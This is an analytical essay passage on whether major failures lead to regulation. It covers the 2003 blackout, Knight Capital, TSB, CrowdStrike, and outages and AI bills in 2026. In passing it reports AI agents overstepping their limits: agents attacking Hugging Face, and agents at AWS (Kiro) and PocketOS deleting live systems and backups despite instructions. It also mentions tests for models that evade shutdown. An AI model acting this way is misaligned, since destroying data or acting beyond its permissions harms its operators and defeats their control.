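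In a working paper, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), Birkland drops an assumption of his earlier theory, that a disaster makes its causes clearer. He now thinks that a large event often becomes a symbol that each group attaches to a policy it already wanted. For example, the attacks of 11 September 2001 succeeded partly because hijackers could carry weapons aboard and open cockpit doors. Yet one of the first laws to follow was the Patriot Act, which contained many criminal justice measures that the political right had sought for years.

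People can therefore easily overstate a disaster's influence on regulation. To judge whether a failure led to a rule, it helps to know whether the rule had been proposed before the failure, how soon afterward it was adopted, and whether it would have prevented the failure.

### The 2003 blackout and the power grid

On 14 August 2003 a power failure spread across eight US states and parts of Canada. It left about 50 million people without electricity and cost roughly $10 billion. Two years later, Congress made reliability standards for the grid mandatory.

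The idea was much older, as *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025) recounts. Both authors are lawyers at FERC, the US energy regulator, but write in their own names. After an earlier blackout in 1965, power companies formed a council, now called NERC, to set voluntary standards, which it relied on peer pressure to enforce. By 1997 the industry was opening up to competition, and a panel advising NERC recommended mandatory standards. NERC's board approved the wording of a law in February 1999. Several bills in Congress included it, but none passed.

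The blackout gave supporters of mandatory rules much better evidence. Investigators from both countries found that several organisations had broken the voluntary standards and that this had helped to cause the failure. Even so, Congress had still not passed the mandatory rules a year later, according to The Electricity Forum's *Utilities Still Fumbling a Year After Blackout*. It passed them in August 2005, using NERC's text almost word for word. FERC approved the first mandatory standards in March 2007, according to its *Statement* (2007).

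The blackout probably led to the law's passage, but it was not the source of the idea. The provision was also part of a much larger energy act, which had other supporters. Companies had ignored voluntary standards, and the law made them compulsory, so it addressed the cause of the failure more directly than in most of the other best-known cases where a failure led to regulation.

### The flash crash and Knight Capital

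On 6 May 2010 the prices of many American shares collapsed and recovered within minutes, as automated trading programs sold into a falling market. Five weeks later, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, responded by approving a rule to pause trading in certain shares if the price moves 10% or more in five minutes (SEC, 2010). In 2012 it approved a successor, "Limit Up-Limit Down", which the SEC's *Investor Bulletin* describes.

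The crash clearly caused this change. The SEC could move quickly because it didn't need a new law, the exchanges themselves proposed the rules, and similar market-wide trading pauses already existed.

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a large trading firm, started using new trading software, but a technician had failed to install it on one of eight servers. Orders sent to that server restarted an old function that Knight had stopped using years earlier, and in about 45 minutes the firm made millions of unwanted trades. As at RBS two months earlier, rolling back the software made things worse. When staff removed the new software from the other seven servers while looking for the cause, the old function started running there too. Knight lost almost $460 million and needed $400 million from investors to stay solvent, according to Arnold & Porter's *SEC Makes Cybersecurity Mandatory for Securities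 Exchanges* (2014). The fault was in ordinary software, not AI.

Accounts of Knight's failure often mention the SEC's *Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity* (2014), which sets rules for the technology of exchanges and other important market systems. Knight's failure was one of several incidents behind the proposal, along with technical failures during the initial public offerings of Facebook and the exchange company BATS. But two facts weaken the link between Knight's failure and the regulation.

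A rule in force since 2011 already required firms like Knight to keep controls that stop mistaken or duplicate orders. Knight paid $12 million to settle charges that it had broken this rule, Mondaq reports. Knight was a broker-dealer, and the new regulation also left out most broker-dealers, according to another Mondaq article. The SEC admitted that some of the excluded firms could endanger the market, in a passage quoted in Akin Gump's *SEC Adopts New Regulation to Govern the Technology Systems*. Its chair asked staff to advise on extending the rules, according to Gibson Dunn (2014). The SEC proposed an extension to large broker-dealers in 2023 and withdrew it in 2025.

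Knight's failure therefore helped justify a regulation that would have done little to prevent it. The regulation is much better suited to the failures at exchanges.

### TSB and CrowdStrike

Work on Britain's operational resilience rules probably began before TSB's disastrous change of systems. The Bank of England and the FCA published a discussion paper on the new approach in July 2018, less than three months after TSB's customers lost access to their accounts, and regulators seldom develop a policy that quickly. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee had also outlined a framework for cyber resilience in 2017.

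The TSB failure more likely strengthened support for a policy already in development. That failure and outages at Visa and Barclays prompted Parliament's Treasury Committee to open an inquiry into bank IT failures later in 2018. Regulators finished the rules in 2021 and gave banks until March 2025 to comply fully, almost seven years after the TSB failure. The rules would have made TSB plan for an outage longer than the 48 hours its guides covered, but would not have stopped it from moving all its customers in one weekend.

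CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 disrupted far more organisations than TSB's failure did, yet Congress passed no comparable law. A House subcommittee questioned one of the company's senior executives that September, and he apologised. By then CrowdStrike had begun releasing its rules in stages, which made legislation much less urgent.

Kingdon's account suggests other reasons. No bill on software updates had been waiting for years, the way NERC's had, and no single regulator was responsible for updates across airlines, hospitals and banks. The victims were spread over so many industries that no one group had a strong reason to keep pressing for a law. These explanations fit the facts, but we can't test them because we can't observe what would have happened in 2024 if a bill had been ready.

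These cases are also a biased sample. People remember the blackout partly because a law followed it, so the cases can't show how often large failures change the rules.

### What changed after November 2026?

The largest response to the November outages had little to do with AI. On 17 November, four days after the ground stop, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress for $50.1 billion to repair the air traffic system. About $10.1 billion was for air traffic control technology, including communications networks. The rest was for airport infrastructure, terminals, five regional control centres and up to 140 control towers, according to Gulf News' *US transport chief defends flight halt, seeks billions for aviation upgrades*.

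Like the grid law, the plan predated the failure. In July 2025 Duffy told lawmakers that a full overhaul would cost $31.5 billion, of which they had just granted $12.5 billion, according to The Spokesman-Review's *GOP lawmakers seek details of air traffic revamp before giving more funding*. Shortly before the ground stop, the administration was seeking another $30 billion. Asked about the increase, Duffy said he had "decided to put everything on the table", CBS News' *Duffy pitches skeptical Senate GOP on $50 billion for FAA* reports. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, said he was "furious".

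Other Republicans doubted that all of the money was for safety. WFTV's *Congress skeptical as Trump officials seek $50B for air travel system* quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee responsible for aviation, as saying he did not expect Congress to fund the full amount. Democrats complained that $9.1 billion of the earlier money remained unspent. At a House hearing on 1 December, lawmakers objected to the lack of detail in the two-page request, and FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford promised a fuller explanation, FedScoop reports. A Senate subcommittee called Duffy to answer questions the following day about the ground stop and the money, according to AVweb (2026).

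Old equipment is a real problem, but the ground stop happened while a contractor, L3Harris, was replacing it. Kennedy was willing to pay for replacing copper wires with optical fibre, the work L3Harris was doing when the network failed. FedScoop reports that L3Harris had 69 of the new routers in operation and that the project is expected to cover more than 3,600. At least two of the 69 malfunctioned. At that rate, the whole project would bring about 100 malfunctions, though the true rate is very uncertain and the FAA has switched off the suspect function. More money would speed up the replacement, so Congress has good reason to ask how L3Harris will test each installation and undo a bad one.

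Bank regulators acted faster than Congress. Unnamed sources told Vicens and Anand that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises large US banks, was calling banks within minutes of the JPMorgan outage. One said the OCC planned a "deep dive" to check what it had been told. Its head, Jonathan Gould, publicly called the outage "an isolated incident". A review could establish whether a rushed patch was responsible, but US bank examiners usually keep their findings confidential, so the public may never find out.

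The clearest proposal about AI came from Senator Mark Warner, who blamed the outages on the rush to patch weaknesses that AI had uncovered. He wants a law requiring companies to disclose AI-related risks, as part of a wider package on AI financing, according to WVTF's *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors are* (2026). "If you'd had a rule-based system in place, we would have warned people," he said. He also said there was no evidence that AI played a part in the ground stop.

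A rule requiring advance notice of major software upgrades would let hospitals postpone work that needs email and airlines keep spare crews ready. But it would have done little in November. Microsoft installed its defective fix in July, so a notice would have expired long before the failure. The FAA's trouble began with one router among thousands, and few people would have called that a major upgrade. Public notice of an urgent security patch could also help attackers find systems that are still exposed.

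Congress did more after the July attack on Hugging Face, although that attack disrupted far fewer people. Two days after OpenAI said its agents were involved, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the incident. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down AI systems it considers capable of catastrophic harm, with fines of up to $20 million a day for refusing, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*.

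In September, two other House members announced a Stop Rogue AI Act, also citing the attack. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) says the bill would ask the government's standards institute for guidance on tracking AI agents and monitoring what they do. Such guidance could also help prevent ordinary outages, since a company can't limit the permissions of agents it doesn't know it is running.

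The difference probably comes from how clear the cause was. OpenAI admitted that its agents had carried out the attack. In November, the operators gave several unrelated explanations or almost none, and lawmakers could not easily base an AI bill on an explanation such as a router problem in Arkansas.

At least one of the July bills was drafted before the attack. The FRONTIER Act would require developers of the most powerful models to plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept outside review. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July but had released a draft on 4 June, more than a month before the attack (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By late November, one sponsor was rewriting it to require more incident reporting, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The roundup also describes a new House caucus that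 plans to assess the causes of AI malfunctions for Congress, but it does not connect either step with the November outages.

If Congress passes an AI law in 2027, the outages will be only one possible cause. Democrats won control of both chambers on 3 November, nine days before Microsoft's email failed. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The poll was taken before the outages, so it doesn't measure how voters reacted to them. It also combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose for their use of electricity and water. President Trump, who would have to sign most new laws, has called the idea of AI destroying the world a "hoax".

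### Is an outage a useful warning shot?

A warning shot is a limited AI failure that people take as evidence of a much larger danger. Some supporters of regulation hope for one that does little harm, because it might persuade governments to act before a catastrophe. Outages could be warning shots, but the better argument for regulation is that outages hurt people who had no say in the risk.

Shops that had never dealt with Rogers lost debit payments when its network failed. A company has little financial reason to prevent such losses. Suppose extra testing would cost a cloud provider $2 million a year and cut its yearly chance of a huge outage from 3% to 2%. An outage would cost the provider $100 million and everyone else $900 million. The testing would save the provider an average of $1 million a year, which is less than it costs, but would save society as a whole $10 million. A rule can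 require the provider to do such testing even though it loses money by it.

Bad incentives are only part of the explanation, however. Knight Capital bore the losses from its own mistake and nearly collapsed, so it had a strong reason to check its servers. It was also breaking an existing rule. The firm's self-interest and the rule did not prevent the faulty software installation, which suggests that regulators also need to test whether controls work.

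Limited failures also show which controls are missing. The PocketOS deletion exposed a weakness that many of Railway's customers may not have known about, and Railway then fixed it. A theoretical paper about AI agents would probably not have had the same effect.

One of the strongest objections comes from people who worry most about catastrophe. Lawmakers have limited time, and public attention fades. If lawmakers respond to an outage with rules about downtime, they may believe they have dealt with AI risk and leave more dangerous problems alone. A model that helps criminals design a biological weapon might never interrupt a service. The aviation request shows how far a response can stray from the original problem, since the ground stop became an argument for new airport terminals.

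An outage can also persuade people that there is no danger. Birkland writes that the Three Mile Island accident did no visible damage and by all accounts killed nobody, and that supporters of nuclear power presented it as a success because backup systems had prevented a disaster. Companies could make the same argument about an AI outage that engineers repaired the same day. They can also blame the user, as Amazon did after its agent Kiro deleted a live system.

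If campaigners blame AI for the November outages and investigators then find a bad router and an old bug, lawmakers may distrust the next warning, even if it is correct. The Los Angeles Times quotes Marcus Rogers, a cybersecurity researcher at Purdue University, who objected to officials' reassurances because companies said they didn't know the cause but were sure it was not a cyberattack. His objection also applies to anyone who was sure that AI was the cause.

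Badly written rules could also make outages or attacks worse by delaying urgent patches. Suppose a bank can install a patch today without testing it, with a 1% chance of an outage that costs $20 million, or avoid that risk by testing the patch for five days. Installing it today has an expected cost of $200,000. If criminals are already exploiting the weakness, and each day of waiting brings a 1% chance of an equally costly break-in, waiting has an expected cost of about $1 million. If nobody is exploiting it and the daily chance is 0.01%, the expected cost of waiting is about $10,000. A rule that always required five days of testing would make sense only in the second case. Regulators could allow a faster process for weaknesses that attackers are known to be exploiting and review those decisions afterward.

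Some critics of regulation would rather rely on lawsuits, arguing that suppliers would test more carefully if they had to pay for the damage they caused, and no official would need to decide how. But suppliers limit their liability by contract. Delta Air Lines says the CrowdStrike outage cost it about $500 million, and it sued the company in October 2024. CrowdStrike's lawyers had already argued that the contract capped any liability in the single-digit millions. People outside the contract usually do worse, because American and English courts seldom let them recover purely financial losses caused by carelessness. Lawmakers could change this. Lau and colleagues describe a roadmap in which the business group Leadership Now Project asks for AI liability rules as well as mandatory incident reports.

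Procurement is another alternative. A large customer can refuse to buy software unless the supplier releases changes in stages and proves that it can reverse them. This can work without a new law, and the customer can adapt the terms to its own systems. It helps small hospitals and shops much less, because they have to accept standard contracts. Even a large customer can't be sure that its contract will prevent failures. The FAA pays L3Harris about $1 billion to maintain its network, yet a technician could still force through an installation that stopped flights across the country.

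### Which measures does an outage support?

"AI safety regulation" covers measures with quite different purposes. An outage can be strong evidence for one of them and irrelevant to another.

| Measure | Problem it addresses | Failures that support it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent investigation of incidents | Companies don't explain what failed or why | JPMorgan and Apple in November 2026, Kiro at AWS | How many other outages involved AI |
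| Limits on agents' permissions | An agent's mistake destroys live data and backups | PocketOS | How often agents make such mistakes |
| Staged rollout | A bad change reaches everyone at once | CrowdStrike | How quickly to release urgent patches |
| Tested recovery | Engineers can't restore a service in time | RBS, TSB and Rogers | How much practice is worth its cost |
| Evaluation of dangerous capabilities | A model could help attackers or escape control | None directly | Which models are dangerous, and whether tests can reveal it |

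Such failures most strongly support investigation, because it is useful whatever the cause. The 2003 blackout is the best precedent. Without investigators who had the power to see the records, nobody could have shown that companies had broken the voluntary standards, and the case for compulsory ones would have been weaker. An investigator of AI incidents would need the agent's logs, instructions and permissions, and would have to publish enough for other companies to learn from. Such an investigator could have settled the dispute over Kiro, which depends on what the engineer asked the agent to do.

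Fewer cases support requiring permission limits, but the strongest, PocketOS, is very well documented. Limits are also cheap, and they protect against human mistakes and stolen passwords too, so a regulator doesn't need to know exactly how often agents fail before requiring limits for critical systems. The rule should require the system that holds the data to enforce the limits, because written instructions did not stop the agent at PocketOS.

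The evidence for staged rollout and tested recovery comes mostly from failures that didn't involve AI. It is stronger for that, because there are many more such failures, but it also means these measures belong in general resilience rules, which already include some of them for banks. An AI law that covered only AI-written changes would miss updates like CrowdStrike's. Staged rollout also doesn't catch every defect. Microsoft's went through a rollout of several weeks without any sign of trouble.

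The case for evaluating dangerous capabilities needs evidence other than these failures. Before a model is released, its developer or a government institute might test whether it can break into a network, help someone make a weapon or avoid shutdown. A deleted database is no evidence of these abilities, because a weak model with excessive permissions can delete one just as easily as a capable model can.

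The patching rush of 2026 comes closest to an exception. It shows that AI models can find serious weaknesses faster than people can repair them, which is dangerous in the wrong hands. But the evidence for this is the weaknesses the models found, such as the PHP flaws that specialists had thought too complex to exploit, and it would be just as strong if every patch had installed perfectly and the NSA's network had stayed up.
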